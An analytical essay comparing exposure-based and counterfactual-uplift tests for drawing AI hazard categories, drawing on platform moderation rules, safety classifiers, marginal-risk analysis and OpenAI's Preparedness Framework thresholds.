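# Counterfactual uplift and harmful exposure as tests for defining hazard categories in AI systems

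## What a hazard category is, and two ways to draw one

A hazard category is a named class of requests or answers that a policy, a benchmark or a classifier treats as potentially harmful. "Hate", "suicide and self-harm" and "indiscriminate weapons" are typical names. Companies that run chatbots use these categories to decide what their models should refuse, and outside testers use them to grade how well the refusals work.

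Reviewers can use either of two tests to decide what belongs in a hazard category. Under the exposure test, they judge a text by the harm that follows when people see it or when it spreads. This test comes from content moderation, the policing of what users post on online platforms. Under the uplift test, reviewers judge a text, or a whole model, by what it enables someone to do that they couldn't do without it. The two tests give the same result for many texts, but they differ on some of the most dangerous ones and on some that are offensive but not dangerous.

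### Hazard, harm and risk

Safety engineers distinguish between harm, hazard and risk, words that other people use interchangeably. Harm is damage, such as an injury or an emptied bank account. A hazard is a potential source of harm. Risk combines the probability of the harm with its severity. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on how developers argue that an advanced AI system is safe, takes these definitions from safety engineering, and the glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) has similar definitions. OECD's *Name it to tame it* gives the example of a chemical plant, where the risk from an explosion is greater if the plant is in a densely populated area. The hazard is the same in either location because the tanks are the same.

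A language model can be a source of hazards in this sense. One hazard listed in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) is a model whose output encodes bias that disproportionately harms or benefits different groups. The paper rates the associated risk as critical because incitement or discrimination may injure several people.

A hazard category is a class of text. The OECD, an intergovernmental body, instead uses "AI hazard" for an event in which the development or use of an AI system is potentially harmful, and "AI incident" for an event in which harm results. In *AILUMINATE*, Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025) adopt the OECD's definitions but apply them to what a chatbot writes. Their benchmark, built for the nonprofit MLCommons, has twelve hazard categories, from violent crimes to defamation. They state that they did not develop the taxonomy to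 assess the risk of actual harm. A bad grade therefore shows that a chatbot often wrote text that the benchmark's rules forbid, but it is not evidence of how many people such text would injure.

A hazard category's name settles very little without a written policy that states what falls under it. For indiscriminate weapons, Ghosh and colleagues allow answers that describe the creation or use of such weapons and disallow answers that "enable, encourage, or endorse" their creation. Human annotators apply the policy to sample answers, and developers use the resulting labels to train or check a safety classifier, a model that labels prompts or answers as allowed or not allowed under the policy. The AILuminate benchmark uses several such models as a jury because its official test gives each chatbot 12,000 prompts, and human review of every answer would not scale. When a filter blocks a harmless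 question, the fault may lie in the policy, or the classifier may have misapplied a sound policy.

Defining a hazard as a "potential source of harm" doesn't explain why a given category exists, because almost any text could hurt somebody under some circumstances. To draw a category, a developer has to decide which route from text to harm counts.

### Two routes from a text to a harm

On the exposure route, the harm comes from people reading the text or from its circulation. The victim might be the target of a slur, or a voter who believes a false claim about polling day. A reviewer who applies the exposure test therefore looks at wording, stance and audience. For example, the policy in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026), a study of language models as safety judges, assigns low severity to neutral information about a conspiracy theory and high severity to text that promotes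 it, so the rating depends on stance rather than topic. Text can still count as harmful on this test if the reader could have met the same words elsewhere, because an insult can hurt someone who has heard it before.

On the uplift route, harm occurs only if someone acts. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) defines harmful capability uplift as the marginal advantage a determined user gains from a model, relative to open-source documents, search engines and commodity software. Those alternatives make up the counterfactual baseline, which is the set of tools, sources and help a person is assumed to have without the model. Marginal risk is the risk the model adds to the risk that already exists under that baseline.

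Let *p*₀ be the probability that a person succeeds at some harmful task with the baseline tools, and *p*₁ the probability that the same person succeeds with those tools and the model. Uplift can be expressed as the difference, *p*₁ − *p*₀, or the ratio, *p*₁/*p*₀. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses the ratio and calls it "efficacy uplift". The choice matters because the two measures can rank the same gains differently. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model raises a novice's chance of success from 1% to 3% and a skilled attacker's from 40% to 60%. The novice gains more by the ratio (3 against 1.5), but the skilled attacker gains ten times as much by the difference (20 percentage points against 2).

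Neither figure measures risk on its own. If *N* people attempt the task and each success does damage *S*, the expected extra damage is *N* × (*p*₁ − *p*₀) × *S*, provided that the model changes neither *N* nor *S*. That is a strong assumption, because more people may try a task if a model makes it look easy.

The quality of an answer does not measure uplift either, because an expert-level answer may not help people do more than they could without it. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) reports tests of one model on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. The model passed the framework's threshold for expert-level instruction in every domain, and the share of conversations rated expert-level ranged from 19% to 69%. Yet in the chemical domain the evaluators detected no scientific uplift, although one measure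 of operational uplift, which concerns practical tradecraft, came close to the threshold.

### Four texts, two tests

Four texts show how the tests can agree and disagree.

| | Low uplift | High uplift |
|---|---|---|
| **High exposure harm** | A hateful rant | A suicide-method guide |
| **Low exposure harm** | An encyclopaedic history of chemical warfare | A calm, correct answer that fixes a failing step in a dangerous procedure |

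The rant demeans the people it is about and may spread, but it doesn't teach anyone to do anything. The definition of hate in Ghosh and colleagues fits this case. It makes an answer unacceptable if it would "demean or dehumanize" people on the basis of sensitive personal characteristics, and it doesn't mention enabling. A model does help someone who wants ten thousand rants for a harassment campaign, but it helps by supplying volume, and the content of any single rant hardly matters.

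Unlike the rant, the calm answer looks harmless. Suppose a person gets stuck while attempting a dangerous procedure and describes the fault in dry technical language. The model identifies the cause and suggests a correction, and the next attempt works. The exchange contains no slurs or threats, and a stranger might not be able to tell what it was for. This kind of request is capability-driven, meaning that its danger lies in what the answer enables, and its wording and tone reveal little. A reviewer used to treating neutral, informative text as low severity would let it through.

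The suicide-method guide can cause harm in both ways. Reading it may push a person in crisis towards an attempt, and it also supplies the means. The AILuminate policy on suicide and self-harm covers both with the same three verbs it uses for weapons. "Enable" belongs to the uplift test, while "encourage" and "endorse" belong to the exposure test because they concern the effect of the words on the reader's mind. An annotator can therefore mark the guide as a violation without choosing between the tests. The guide is a poor example for arguing that one test is better than the other, because a developer applying either one would have the system refuse.

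A history of chemical warfare scores low on both counterfactual uplift and harmful exposure. Neither score is zero, because the text will name chemical agents and some readers will find accounts of gas attacks distressing. But it degrades no one and doesn't bring the reader any closer to a weapon. A keyword filter would probably still block it.

These placements assume a typical reader. The troubleshooting answer greatly helps a novice who would otherwise have given up, but barely helps a specialist who would have found the fault within the hour. Because uplift depends on the user and the baseline as well as the text, a reviewer cannot judge it from the text alone, as they often can with a slur.

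### One word for both kinds of harm

In early work on chatbot safety, the rant and the answer that debugged the bomb would both have failed the same criterion. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, proposed that an assistant should be "helpful, honest, and harmless". Under "harmless", it listed first that the assistant should not be offensive or discriminatory, even through subtext, and next that it should politely refuse to aid in a dangerous act, such as building a bomb.

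The paper gives a practical reason for its wording, which is that the three criteria are simple and memorable. It also warns that what counts as harmful varies across people, cultures and contexts of use. This is plainly right about offence but much less persuasive about bombs. Cultures may disagree over who may lawfully build a bomb, but whether the instructions for one work does not depend on culture.

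An appendix to the paper comes close to the missing distinction. Askell and colleagues separate conflicts that arise in serving one person from conflicts between people. An honest answer may hurt the feelings of the user who asked for it, while help with a bomb harms somebody else. The first harm comes from reading the text, and the second from an act the text helps someone carry out. But Askell and colleagues were sorting by who is harmed, which does not always match how the text causes harm. The suicide-method guide harms the person who requested it, partly by helping them act.

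With a single label for harm, a rater who must say which of two answers is more harmful has to put an insult and a weapon recipe on one scale, and the label doesn't record which kind of harm the rater had in mind. More recent schemes use more categories. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), on OpenAI's safety training, reports results separately for hateful, erotic, sensitive and illicit requests. Chen, Atkinson and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Harms*, separate "direct output harms" from "misuse and malicious application harms". This only roughly matches the line between exposure and uplift, because they file the deliberate creation of harmful content under misuse. Their division seems to follow the user's intent, so a rant that someone requested on purpose could count as misuse even though it enables nothing.

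### Three levels at which to judge uplift

People who accept the uplift test can still misunderstand each other, because one may be judging a domain while another is judging a model or a single answer.

At the domain level, a developer decides whether a subject should be a hazard category at all. The decision has to account for everyone who might seek that kind of help, and for future models as well as the present one. The severity of the worst outcome weighs heavily. A result from one model can't settle the question, because its successor may provide more uplift. For example, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* found the most concerning uplift in the radiological domain and the least in the biological, but this doesn't show that biological weapons need no category.

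At the level of the model, the decision is whether a system has crossed a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which its developer has said it will add safeguards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's threshold as "material uplift" beyond publicly available research or tools, enough for a non-expert to reliably produce and deploy a CBRN weapon. The natural way to test for this is an uplift trial, which compares people who have the model with people who have only the baseline tools. The trial measures the uplift, but someone still has to decide how much counts as "material", and the paper criticises the developer for never specifying this.

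An annotator or a classifier decides whether an individual answer breaks the rule. Nobody can run a trial to measure the uplift from every answer, so policies rely on visible signs in the text. The guidance in Ghosh and colleagues generally permits information that is generic, high-level and too indirect to act on. It forbids answers that help with crime or self-harm by combining available information into a plan of action, even when the user has shown no malicious intent. These signs are reasonable proxies for uplift, but they do not measure it.

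Conclusions drawn at one level do not carry over to another. A model well below its developer's threshold can still write an answer that violates the policy, and a model above the threshold will mostly help with harmless requests such as chemistry homework. The effects of single answers also don't add up in any simple way. Suppose a user asks a model fifty questions over a month and each reply removes one small obstacle. An uplift trial would measure the combined effect, but a classifier that scores the replies one at a time might flag none of them. Similarly, the fact that a particular paragraph about nerve agents is in every university library is relevant to judging that paragraph, but it does little to settle whether chemical weapons should be a hazard category.

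## The case for judging content by the harm of seeing or spreading it

Social networks and newspaper comment sections needed rules about harmful text well before chatbots became popular. A moderator on such a site decides whether other people see a text that someone has already written, but can't control what they do after reading it. The people who built moderation systems therefore defined most of their categories by how words and images affect the people who see them.

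### How moderators defined their categories

Perspective, a free scoring tool, has the plainest definition. Jigsaw, a subsidiary of Google, launched it in 2017 to help websites manage comments. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and "likely to make someone leave a discussion". Human annotators labelled online comments under that definition, and a model trained on their labels scores new ones. The last part of the definition reflects the tool's purpose, since Jigsaw says toxic speech makes people, especially marginalised people, less likely to take part online. Under this definition, a comment is toxic because of its likely effect on a conversation, whether or not it teaches anyone anything.

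The much longer rulebooks of large platforms rest partly on the same reasoning. Meta's *Community Standards* justify removing threatening content on the ground that it can "intimidate, exclude or silence others". An older version of Meta's hate speech rule gave a similar reason, that such speech intimidates people and shuts them out, and added that it can sometimes encourage violence offline. The current rule, *Hateful Conduct*, covers slurs, dehumanising speech and harmful stereotypes, but lets people repeat a slur to condemn it or report on it. YouTube's *Violent or graphic content policies* forbid gore "intended to shock or disgust viewers", which is close to a pure exposure test.

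OpenAI adopted the approach for language models. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang et al., 2022) describes the classifier behind the company's moderation tool, which developers can use to screen user input and model output. The classifier has five top-level categories, some of them graded by severity. In the hate category, the most severe grade covers threats and calls for violence, and a lower one covers derogatory stereotypes. Neutral statements about a group are acceptable, as is hate speech that someone quotes to comment on it. The violence category covers content that "depicts or shows support for physical violence". A dry set of bomb-making instructions neither depicts violence nor shows support for it, so it would fit none of the five categories.

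*Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023), which introduced Meta's first classifier for chatbots, sets out six categories, including one for guns and illegal weapons and another for criminal planning. Both cover statements that encourage or condone a crime and statements that "could help people plan or execute" one. Like the AILuminate policy on weapons, this wording combines the two tests. It sets no baseline, so an answer could count as help even if the user already had the same information.

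OpenAI's tool acquired similar categories in stages. By December 2023, when Inan and colleagues compared it with their own, it had eleven categories, including one for self-harm instructions. On 26 September 2024, OpenAI added two categories for other illicit advice, which it announced in *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model*. "Illicit" covers instructions or advice on wrongdoing, and "illicit/violent" covers wrongdoing that also involves violence. Both applied only to text at launch. OpenAI's example of an illicit phrase was "how to shoplift". Few people need a chatbot to learn that, so the category evidently applies even to advice that adds little to what the reader could already do.

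The table below lists the categories side by side. The platform entries come from the topics in YouTube's *Community Guidelines* and the section names in Meta's *Community Standards*, excluding Meta's sections on accounts, spam and intellectual property.

| Scheme | Categories on weapons, crime or hacking | Other categories |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Violence and incitement; dangerous organisations and individuals; coordinating harm and promoting crime; fraud and scams; restricted goods and services; cybersecurity | Hateful conduct; bullying and harassment; suicide, self-injury and eating disorders; child and adult sexual exploitation; human exploitation; nudity; sexual solicitation; violent and graphic content; privacy violations; misinformation |
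| YouTube | Harmful or dangerous content; regulated goods | Child safety; sex and nudity; self-harm; hate speech; predatory behaviour; graphic violence; malicious attacks; misinformation |
| Perspective | None | Toxicity; severe toxicity; insult; profanity; identity attack; threat; sexually explicit |
| OpenAI, 2022 | None | Sexual content; hateful content; violence; self-harm; harassment |
| OpenAI, September 2024 | Illicit; illicit/violent | Hate; harassment; self-harm; sexual; violence (eleven categories with their subdivisions) |
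| Llama Guard, 2023 | Guns and illegal weapons; regulated or controlled substances; criminal planning; violence and hate (in part) | Sexual content; suicide and self-harm |

None of the three AI tools has a category named for hacking, which would have to fall under criminal planning or illicit advice.

A missing category has practical consequences. On the weapons prompts in their own test set, Inan and colleagues scored Llama Guard at 0.798, where 1 is perfect. OpenAI's tool, which had no illicit categories yet, scored 0.035, and Perspective scored 0.054. Llama Guard had an advantage because its training data was labelled under the same policy, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about the quality of the engineering. But a developer who relied on either older tool to stop weapons advice would have had almost no protection.

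### Why moderators prefer this test

The exposure test lets a reviewer work mainly from the text. To decide whether a post demeans a religious group, the reviewer needs the post, the surrounding conversation and the written rule. It hardly matters who the readers are or what equipment they own.

The audience still matters to some extent. Facebook's *Updating the Values That Inform Our Community Standards* (2019) acknowledges that words can "affect people differently" depending on their community, language or background. Markov and colleagues point out that "I will kill you" counts as violence under their scheme but may be unobjectionable in fiction. In such cases a human reviewer can usually find the missing context by reading more of the page. Software can go wrong even on plain sentences. AlgorithmWatch's *Automated moderation tool from Google* reports that Perspective gave "As a Black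 woman, I agree with the previous comment" a 32% probability of being toxic, against 3% for the same sentence with "French man". Neither sentence is rude, and a person applying Jigsaw's definition would have no trouble with them. The error comes from what the model learned from its data, so it doesn't show that the definition is unworkable.

Moderators can also train annotators to apply these categories consistently. At OpenAI, researchers wrote detailed definitions, made the categories as mutually exclusive as they could, and held regular calibration sessions on borderline cases and on examples where annotators and internal auditors disagreed. They then revised the instructions and added examples. In a random sample of OpenAI's traffic, 96.57% of texts were safe, so an annotator who marked everything safe would have agreed with an auditor nearly all the time. For each category, the auditors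 instead reviewed ten texts that annotators had marked as undesired, to find false alarms, and ten that the model scored as more likely than not to be undesired, to find misses.

Without such training, agreement can be poor. Markov and colleagues cite a study of hate speech by Waseem (2016) in which agreement between the study's authors, amateur annotators and experts was only 14%. They also warn that settling disputes by majority vote can erase the views of minorities, who may be the people a slur is aimed at. Calibration therefore gets annotators to agree on what the rule says, but not necessarily on what hurts. Consistency is still very valuable to a company that must treat millions of users alike, and overt abuse is comparatively easy to label. *Guardians and Offenders* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 372 studies of language models and harmful content and found that most dealt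 with slurs, stereotypes, profanity and similar content, which are "easier to label and benchmark". The same convenience may also have discouraged researchers from studying harms that are harder to label.

Another advantage of the exposure test is that reviewers don't have to research a counterfactual baseline. The test always compares a person who sees a text with the same person not seeing it. Applying the uplift test requires facts about search engines, textbooks and the skills of a hypothetical attacker, all of which change. A moderator with a queue of reported posts can't look these up.

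The strongest argument is that some content does harm each time someone sees it, even if copies already exist. The availability argument, which holds that an answer does no harm if the same information can be freely obtained elsewhere, is therefore plainly wrong for slurs and images of child abuse. A racist message harms the person who receives it just as much when the same message is posted on a thousand other pages. An image of child abuse wrongs the child in it again each time someone new looks at it, however long it has been in circulation.

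A simple calculation shows why the two tests give different results for content that is already widely available. If *v* people see a copy and each viewing does an average harm of *h*, the copy does harm *v* × *h*, however many other copies exist. Uplift shrinks as instructions become easier to find, because a person's chance of success without the AI model (*p*₀) rises towards the chance with it (*p*₁). The calculation assumes that *h* stays constant with repetition, which is doubtful for some content. A viewer who has seen many gory videos may be less shocked by the next one. The assumption is much safer for abuse images, because the main victim is the child depicted and the viewer's familiarity with the material is irrelevant.

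Moderation technology already reflects this reasoning. *SoK* (2023), a survey of content moderation for encrypted messaging, describes detecting problematic content either by training a classifier or by matching what users send against a dataset of content already identified as problematic. Matching finds only copies of known items, so a service that excused material for being available elsewhere would have little reason to use matching.

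The repeated-copy argument works only for harm that comes from seeing or spreading the content, so it doesn't show that a second copy of a bomb recipe does as much damage as the first.

### Platform rules on bomb-making and hacking

Inan and colleagues write that the potential harms in human-written content "are typically limited to hate speech". This is a fair description of research datasets, but it does not show that content moderation dealt only with offensive speech or that dangerous instructions became an issue only with chatbots. The datasets they list come from places such as Twitter, Reddit and the white supremacist forum Stormfront. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) likewise report in *Legilimens* that earlier definitions of unsafe content often consisted of profanity, insults, threats, sexual content and incitement.

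The platforms' own rules were broader. Meta's *Facebook Community Standards* begin with a group of policies headed "Violence and criminal behavior", and Facebook's published rules already restricted weapon-making instructions in 2018. In July 2019, Firstpost (2019) reported that YouTube had added "instructional hacking and phishing" to its list of forbidden content. Three years later, OpenAI published a taxonomy that had no category for such instructions.

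Meta's *Violence and Incitement* policy sets different conditions for weapons and explosives. It bars instructions for making or using weapons if the post openly states a "goal to seriously injure or kill people", or if its images show or simulate that outcome. It still allows such posts if the context shows a non-violent purpose, such as martial arts or military training. The policy bars instructions for explosives even without a stated goal, unless there is "context that the content is for a non-violent purpose", such as fireworks or fishing.

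YouTube's *Harmful or dangerous content policy* depends more heavily on intent. It prohibits instructions for explosives "meant to injure or kill others", and hacking demonstrations "with the intent to steal credentials, compromise personal data, or cause serious harm". It may also allow content with an educational, documentary, scientific or artistic context. The hacking rule quoted in 2019 did not mention intent. It prohibited showing users how to bypass secure computer systems or steal credentials, which security teachers do routinely. 9to5Google reported that YouTube removed videos from Null Byte, a channel that teaches hacking, and then restored them, calling the removal a mistake. Including intent in the rule makes that mistake less likely.

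A case from the war in Sudan shows how reviewers apply the purpose condition. According to Meta's *Weapons Post Linked to Sudan’s Conflict*, the company removed a Facebook post that gave instructions for an improvised incendiary weapon and ended with support for the Sudanese Armed Forces. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, saw the post's advice to "use a helmet" as a sign that the post was a call to action. It also found that violence in support of one side in an armed conflict was not a non-violent purpose. Both findings concern the post's purpose and would hold whether or not readers in Sudan already knew how to make the weapon.

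So the platforms recognised long ago that a text can do harm by helping someone act, which partly anticipated the uplift test. Meta's explosives rule comes closest to that test because it prohibits even calm instructions that contain no threats. One of YouTube's examples also distinguishes describing an activity from enabling it. A documentary about drug use may stay up if it discourages viewers from using drugs and gives no information on how to make or buy them.

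But these rules don't consider what a viewer could have done without the post, which is the comparison that defines uplift. The intent condition can also give the wrong result by the standard of uplift. Meta's weapons rule prohibits useless instructions if the caption states a wish to kill, but it may allow excellent instructions with no caption. This is defensible for a social network, because a post that states a wish to kill is menacing whether or not its instructions work, and a rule against all weapons instructions would also apply to hunters and martial arts teachers.

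The condition is much harder to apply to a chatbot. On YouTube, the person whose intent matters also posts the instructions, but in a chat the model writes the instructions and the user supplies the purpose, which the user doesn't need to mention. A developer that copied the platform rule would catch users who announce a plan to hurt someone but miss those who don't. Llama Guard's policy avoids this problem by testing whether a statement "could help people" commit a crime, but it gives up much of the protection for innocent uses.

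### A chat with no audience

Private chat also creates a problem for the exposure test, even with toxic speech, the kind of content it fits best. Suppose a novelist asks a chatbot to write a bigoted monologue for a villain, reads it alone and closes the window. The people it insults never see it, and the novelist, who asked for it, isn't upset. Perspective defines a toxic comment as one likely to make someone leave a discussion, but nobody is having a discussion here. The monologue also doesn't intimidate or silence anyone, and those were the harms Jigsaw and Meta cited as reasons for having such categories.

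Meta's rules already apply to Messenger, where a message may have a single reader, so privacy alone doesn't create the difficulty. But a chatbot user has usually requested the text, whereas a person can receive abuse on Messenger without asking for it.

Researchers nonetheless applied the old definition to generated text, partly because the tool was available. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022), a paper on testing language models, explains that people who use Perspective for this purpose can't change its definition of toxicity. Perspective was trained on comments from sites such as the *New York Times* and Wikipedia. According to the paper, it is unlikely to give meaningful scores to generated text that differs substantially from those comments in length, topic or style. A high toxicity score for the novelist's monologue would predict how people would react to it in a comment section,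 even though nobody has posted it there.

Defenders of the exposure test can reply that the person who asks for a text may be the one it harms. Inan and colleagues wrote this into their policy, whose sexual content category covers statements that encourage someone "who could be underage" to engage in specific sex acts. Their self-harm rule is stricter. If a user expresses an intent to harm themselves, any response that doesn't link to appropriate health resources is a violation, "even if entirely supportive". Both rules apply even if only the user sees the response. A teenager in crisis may be alone with the chatbot, which may increase the danger.

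This part of the reply succeeds, but it makes the exposure test harder to apply. If the harm depends on the reader being fourteen or suicidal, the reviewer can no longer identify it from the answer alone. The rest of the conversation may help, as it does when the user mentions self-harm, but it seldom establishes the user's age. A developer can then treat every user as a possible child, as Llama Guard's category in effect does by ruling out all erotic text, but adults lose access to material that would not harm them.

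A developer may also object to the monologue because its own product wrote it. Markov and colleagues list reducing "brand risk" as one reason a customer might want a content filter, and a screenshot of a chatbot producing slurs can embarrass the company that runs it. That is a reasonable commercial reason to refuse, but it isn't evidence that the novelist's reading harmed anyone.

The remaining reply is that private text may not stay private. OpenAI's 2022 definition of harassment includes content that "may be used to torment or annoy individuals in real life", which would catch an abusive message while it was still a draft. This concern is valid, but the platform where the user posts the message has a chance to remove it, and Meta's standards explicitly apply to AI-generated content. More importantly, harm from later posting occurs only if the user decides to post. A model adds little to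 a single insult that the user could have typed anyway, and far more to a harassment campaign or a convincing fake image of a classmate. If the case for refusal rests on later posting, the developer has to consider uplift, meaning how much the model adds to what the user could have produced without it.

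## The case for judging answers by what they add

Defenders of the uplift test hold that a developer should count a harm against a model only to the extent that the model made it more likely or worse. A model that repeats what every would-be attacker already knows does neither, even if its answer looks alarming. The test takes work to apply because it requires finding out what attackers could do before the model existed and what defenders were already doing to stop them.

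### Six steps for finding marginal risk

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out six steps for assessing marginal risk. The steps are based on threat modelling, a method security engineers use to work out who might attack a computer system and how. The paper covers open models, whose weights (the numbers that training produces) anyone can download. A developer can't take back released weights and usually can't see what people do with them, so people argued fiercely over how dangerous a release would be. To find the marginal risk of a release, an analyst compares open models with closed ones or with older technologies such as web search.

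The analyst first identifies the threat by naming the misuse, the people who might attempt it and their resources. One of the paper's worked examples is automated vulnerability detection, in which attackers use software to search for security flaws in other software. The attackers could be lone hackers, small groups or states. Writing malware is a separate threat that needs its own analysis, although Kapoor and colleagues note that researchers often lump such threats together as "cybersecurity".

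The analyst next describes the risk that exists without open models. Long before chatbots, attackers were automating the search for flaws with fuzzers, which feed a program malformed input until it fails, and Metasploit, a free toolkit for testing security. Attackers also have an advantage because they need only one working flaw, while defenders have to close them all. The analyst then lists existing defences. Defenders can run the same tools on their own software first, pay outsiders who report flaws, and layer their protections so that one failure doesn't expose everything.

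The analyst looks for evidence of marginal risk only at the fourth step. In February 2024, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that malicious users had successfully automated vulnerability detection with an open model. Sellers on the dark web advertised such tools, but it was unclear whether they relied on open models. It was also not obvious that keeping a model closed would help much. A company can monitor how people use a closed model, but a security engineer checking her own code may send much the same requests as an attacker.

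The fifth step is to judge how easily defenders could respond to a new risk. Here the evidence was encouraging, because researchers had used language models to extend the coverage of a popular fuzzing tool, and Google had added a model to its VirusTotal service to explain what malicious files do. The final step is to state the assumptions, which in this case were that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that more capable models would not dramatically shift the balance between attack and defence. On those assumptions, Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk of open models to be low.

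That judgement was reasonable in early 2024 but is no longer safe to rely on. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra, given suitable tools and access, could discover new flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to attack them without step-by-step human direction. Astra is a closed model, and the announcement concerns what it can do rather than what criminals have done with it, so it doesn't refute the earlier finding about open models. But it undermines the assumption that the balance between attack and defence would stay roughly the same. A finding of low marginal risk holds for particular models at a particular time, so analysts have to reassess the risk when models improve.

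The same six steps gave the opposite result for fake sexual images of real people. Kapoor and colleagues found that open image models added considerable marginal risk, even though people had made such images with Photoshop for years and one bot on the messaging service Telegram had generated more than 100,000 sexualised images of women. The risk was considerable because users could adapt an open model to depict a specific person and then pass it to others who had no editing skills. Defence was also hard, since many of the models could run on a phone. So the uplift test can include a harm that some people could already cause. It also covers content whose victims suffer from exposure, provided that the model makes the content much easier to produce.

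Kapoor and colleagues applied their steps to seven earlier studies of misuse, on subjects from phishing to biological weapons, and found that six had left the analysis incomplete. They added that this didn't make the studies wrong. A study could show convincingly that a model writes good phishing emails without establishing whether spam filters would stop them. They thought much of the disagreement over open models came from researchers analysing different parts of the problem under different assumptions.

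### Counting the added harm

Written out in words, the formula for expected extra damage is:

added harm = attempts × (success rate with the model − success rate without it) × harm per success

In a hypothetical example, a group of beginners and a group of experienced attackers each make 100 attempts. If a model raises the beginners' success rate from 2% to 3%, the ratio of the new rate to the old is 1.5 and there is one extra success. If it raises the experienced attackers' rate from 40% to 50%, the ratio is only 1.25, but there are ten extra successes. A developer that ranked these cases by ratio would protect against the beginners first and would prevent one success instead of ten.

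That might still be the right choice. The single extra success would matter more if each beginner's success did more than ten times the damage of an experienced attacker's. There might also be far more beginners. If 1,000 of them made one attempt each, the same rise of one percentage point would produce ten extra successes, as many as in the experienced group.

The formula also holds the number of attempts fixed. Suppose the model makes the task look manageable, so the beginners make 300 attempts instead of 100. They would have had 2 successes without the model, and they have 9 with it (3% of 300). Of the seven extra successes, one comes from better odds on the original 100 attempts and six come from the 200 new attempts, which the formula leaves out.

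Harm can even rise when the success rate doesn't change at all. If experienced attackers succeed 40% of the time and a model lets them launch 1,000 attacks instead of 100, successes go from 40 to 400. Anyone who compared success rates alone would find no uplift. To allow for such changes, a developer can calculate the total harm twice and subtract:

added harm = (attempts × success rate × harm per success, with the model) − (attempts × success rate × harm per success, without it)

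Developers can't estimate these numbers with much confidence, especially for attacks that nobody has carried out. The formula is more useful as a list of the ways a model can increase harm. A model can make attempts more likely to succeed, lead to more attempts, or make each success more damaging, and developers have worded their capability thresholds around all three.

### How OpenAI decides what to track

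The clearest example of a company using the uplift test to define its categories is OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which explains how the company tracks dangerous abilities and what safeguards they require. OpenAI published the first version, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, in December 2023 to deal with "catastrophic risks posed by increasingly powerful models". The second version, dated 15 April 2025, states how the company chooses which abilities to track.

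An ability becomes a "Tracked Category" if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

1. The risk is plausible, so that OpenAI can identify a causal route from frontier AI to severe harm.
2. It is measurable, so that the company can build or adopt tests that closely follow the potential for that harm.
3. It is severe, meaning that it could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or do hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.
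4. It is net new, meaning that people could not bring about the outcome with existing tools and without frontier AI.
5. It is instantaneous or irremediable, so that the harm is felt at once or nobody has a feasible way to undo it.

The "net new" criterion brings in the uplift test. OpenAI specifies that a net new outcome must be impossible today "as described (including at that scale, by that threat actor, or for that cost)". Known weapons can therefore qualify, even though states have made chemical and biological weapons without AI. For example, an attack that only a state laboratory could once carry out is net new if a lone beginner can now do it. OpenAI gives tools available as of 2021 as an example of existing resources.

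Three categories met all five criteria in 2025: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Hate speech would have failed because a hateful rant is not severe in OpenAI's sense, and people have never needed frontier AI to write one. OpenAI kept its other rules, and according to the framework, the company's wider safety measures cover many harms below this severity. The five criteria determine which dangers receive the closest attention, and a moderation tool can still flag slurs under the exposure test.

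OpenAI wasn't working alone on these criteria. A footnote credits Meta's Frontier AI Framework with having partly informed them.

### Thresholds worded as uplift

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes two levels within each category. A model at "High" could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and a model at "Critical" could open unprecedented ones. OpenAI requires safeguards before it deploys a High model, and for a Critical model it also requires them during development.

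OpenAI's High threshold for biological and chemical capability is almost a definition of uplift. A model reaches it if it can give "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and measures the assistance against unlimited access to the tools of 2021. Because the threats are already known, such a model would leave the harm per success roughly the same, but it would raise the chance that a poorly trained person succeeds, and perhaps the number of people who try.

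For cybersecurity, OpenAI uses different wording. A model reaches High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". It might do so by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. The threshold doesn't mention novices or a baseline year. This makes sense because skilled attackers already succeed often enough, and their time and staff limit how many attacks they can run. OpenAI describes the associated risk as scaling "the volume of existing cyberattacks", as in the case above, where attempts rose from 100 to 1,000 and the success rate stayed at 40%.

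The threshold for AI self-improvement also involves a comparison, although there is no malicious user. A model reaches High if its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a highly capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, relative to the same researchers in 2024. One sign of Critical is that the company can produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustain that pace for several months. The fear is that capabilities would grow faster than people could oversee them.

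| Category in OpenAI's framework | What a model can do at High | Stated comparison | What rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Help novices create known threats | Tools available in 2021 | Mainly the success rate |
| Cybersecurity | Remove bottlenecks to scaling attacks | None beyond "existing" bottlenecks | Mainly the number of attempts |
| AI self-improvement | Do the work of a mid-career engineer for every researcher | OpenAI's researchers in 2024 | The speed of AI research |

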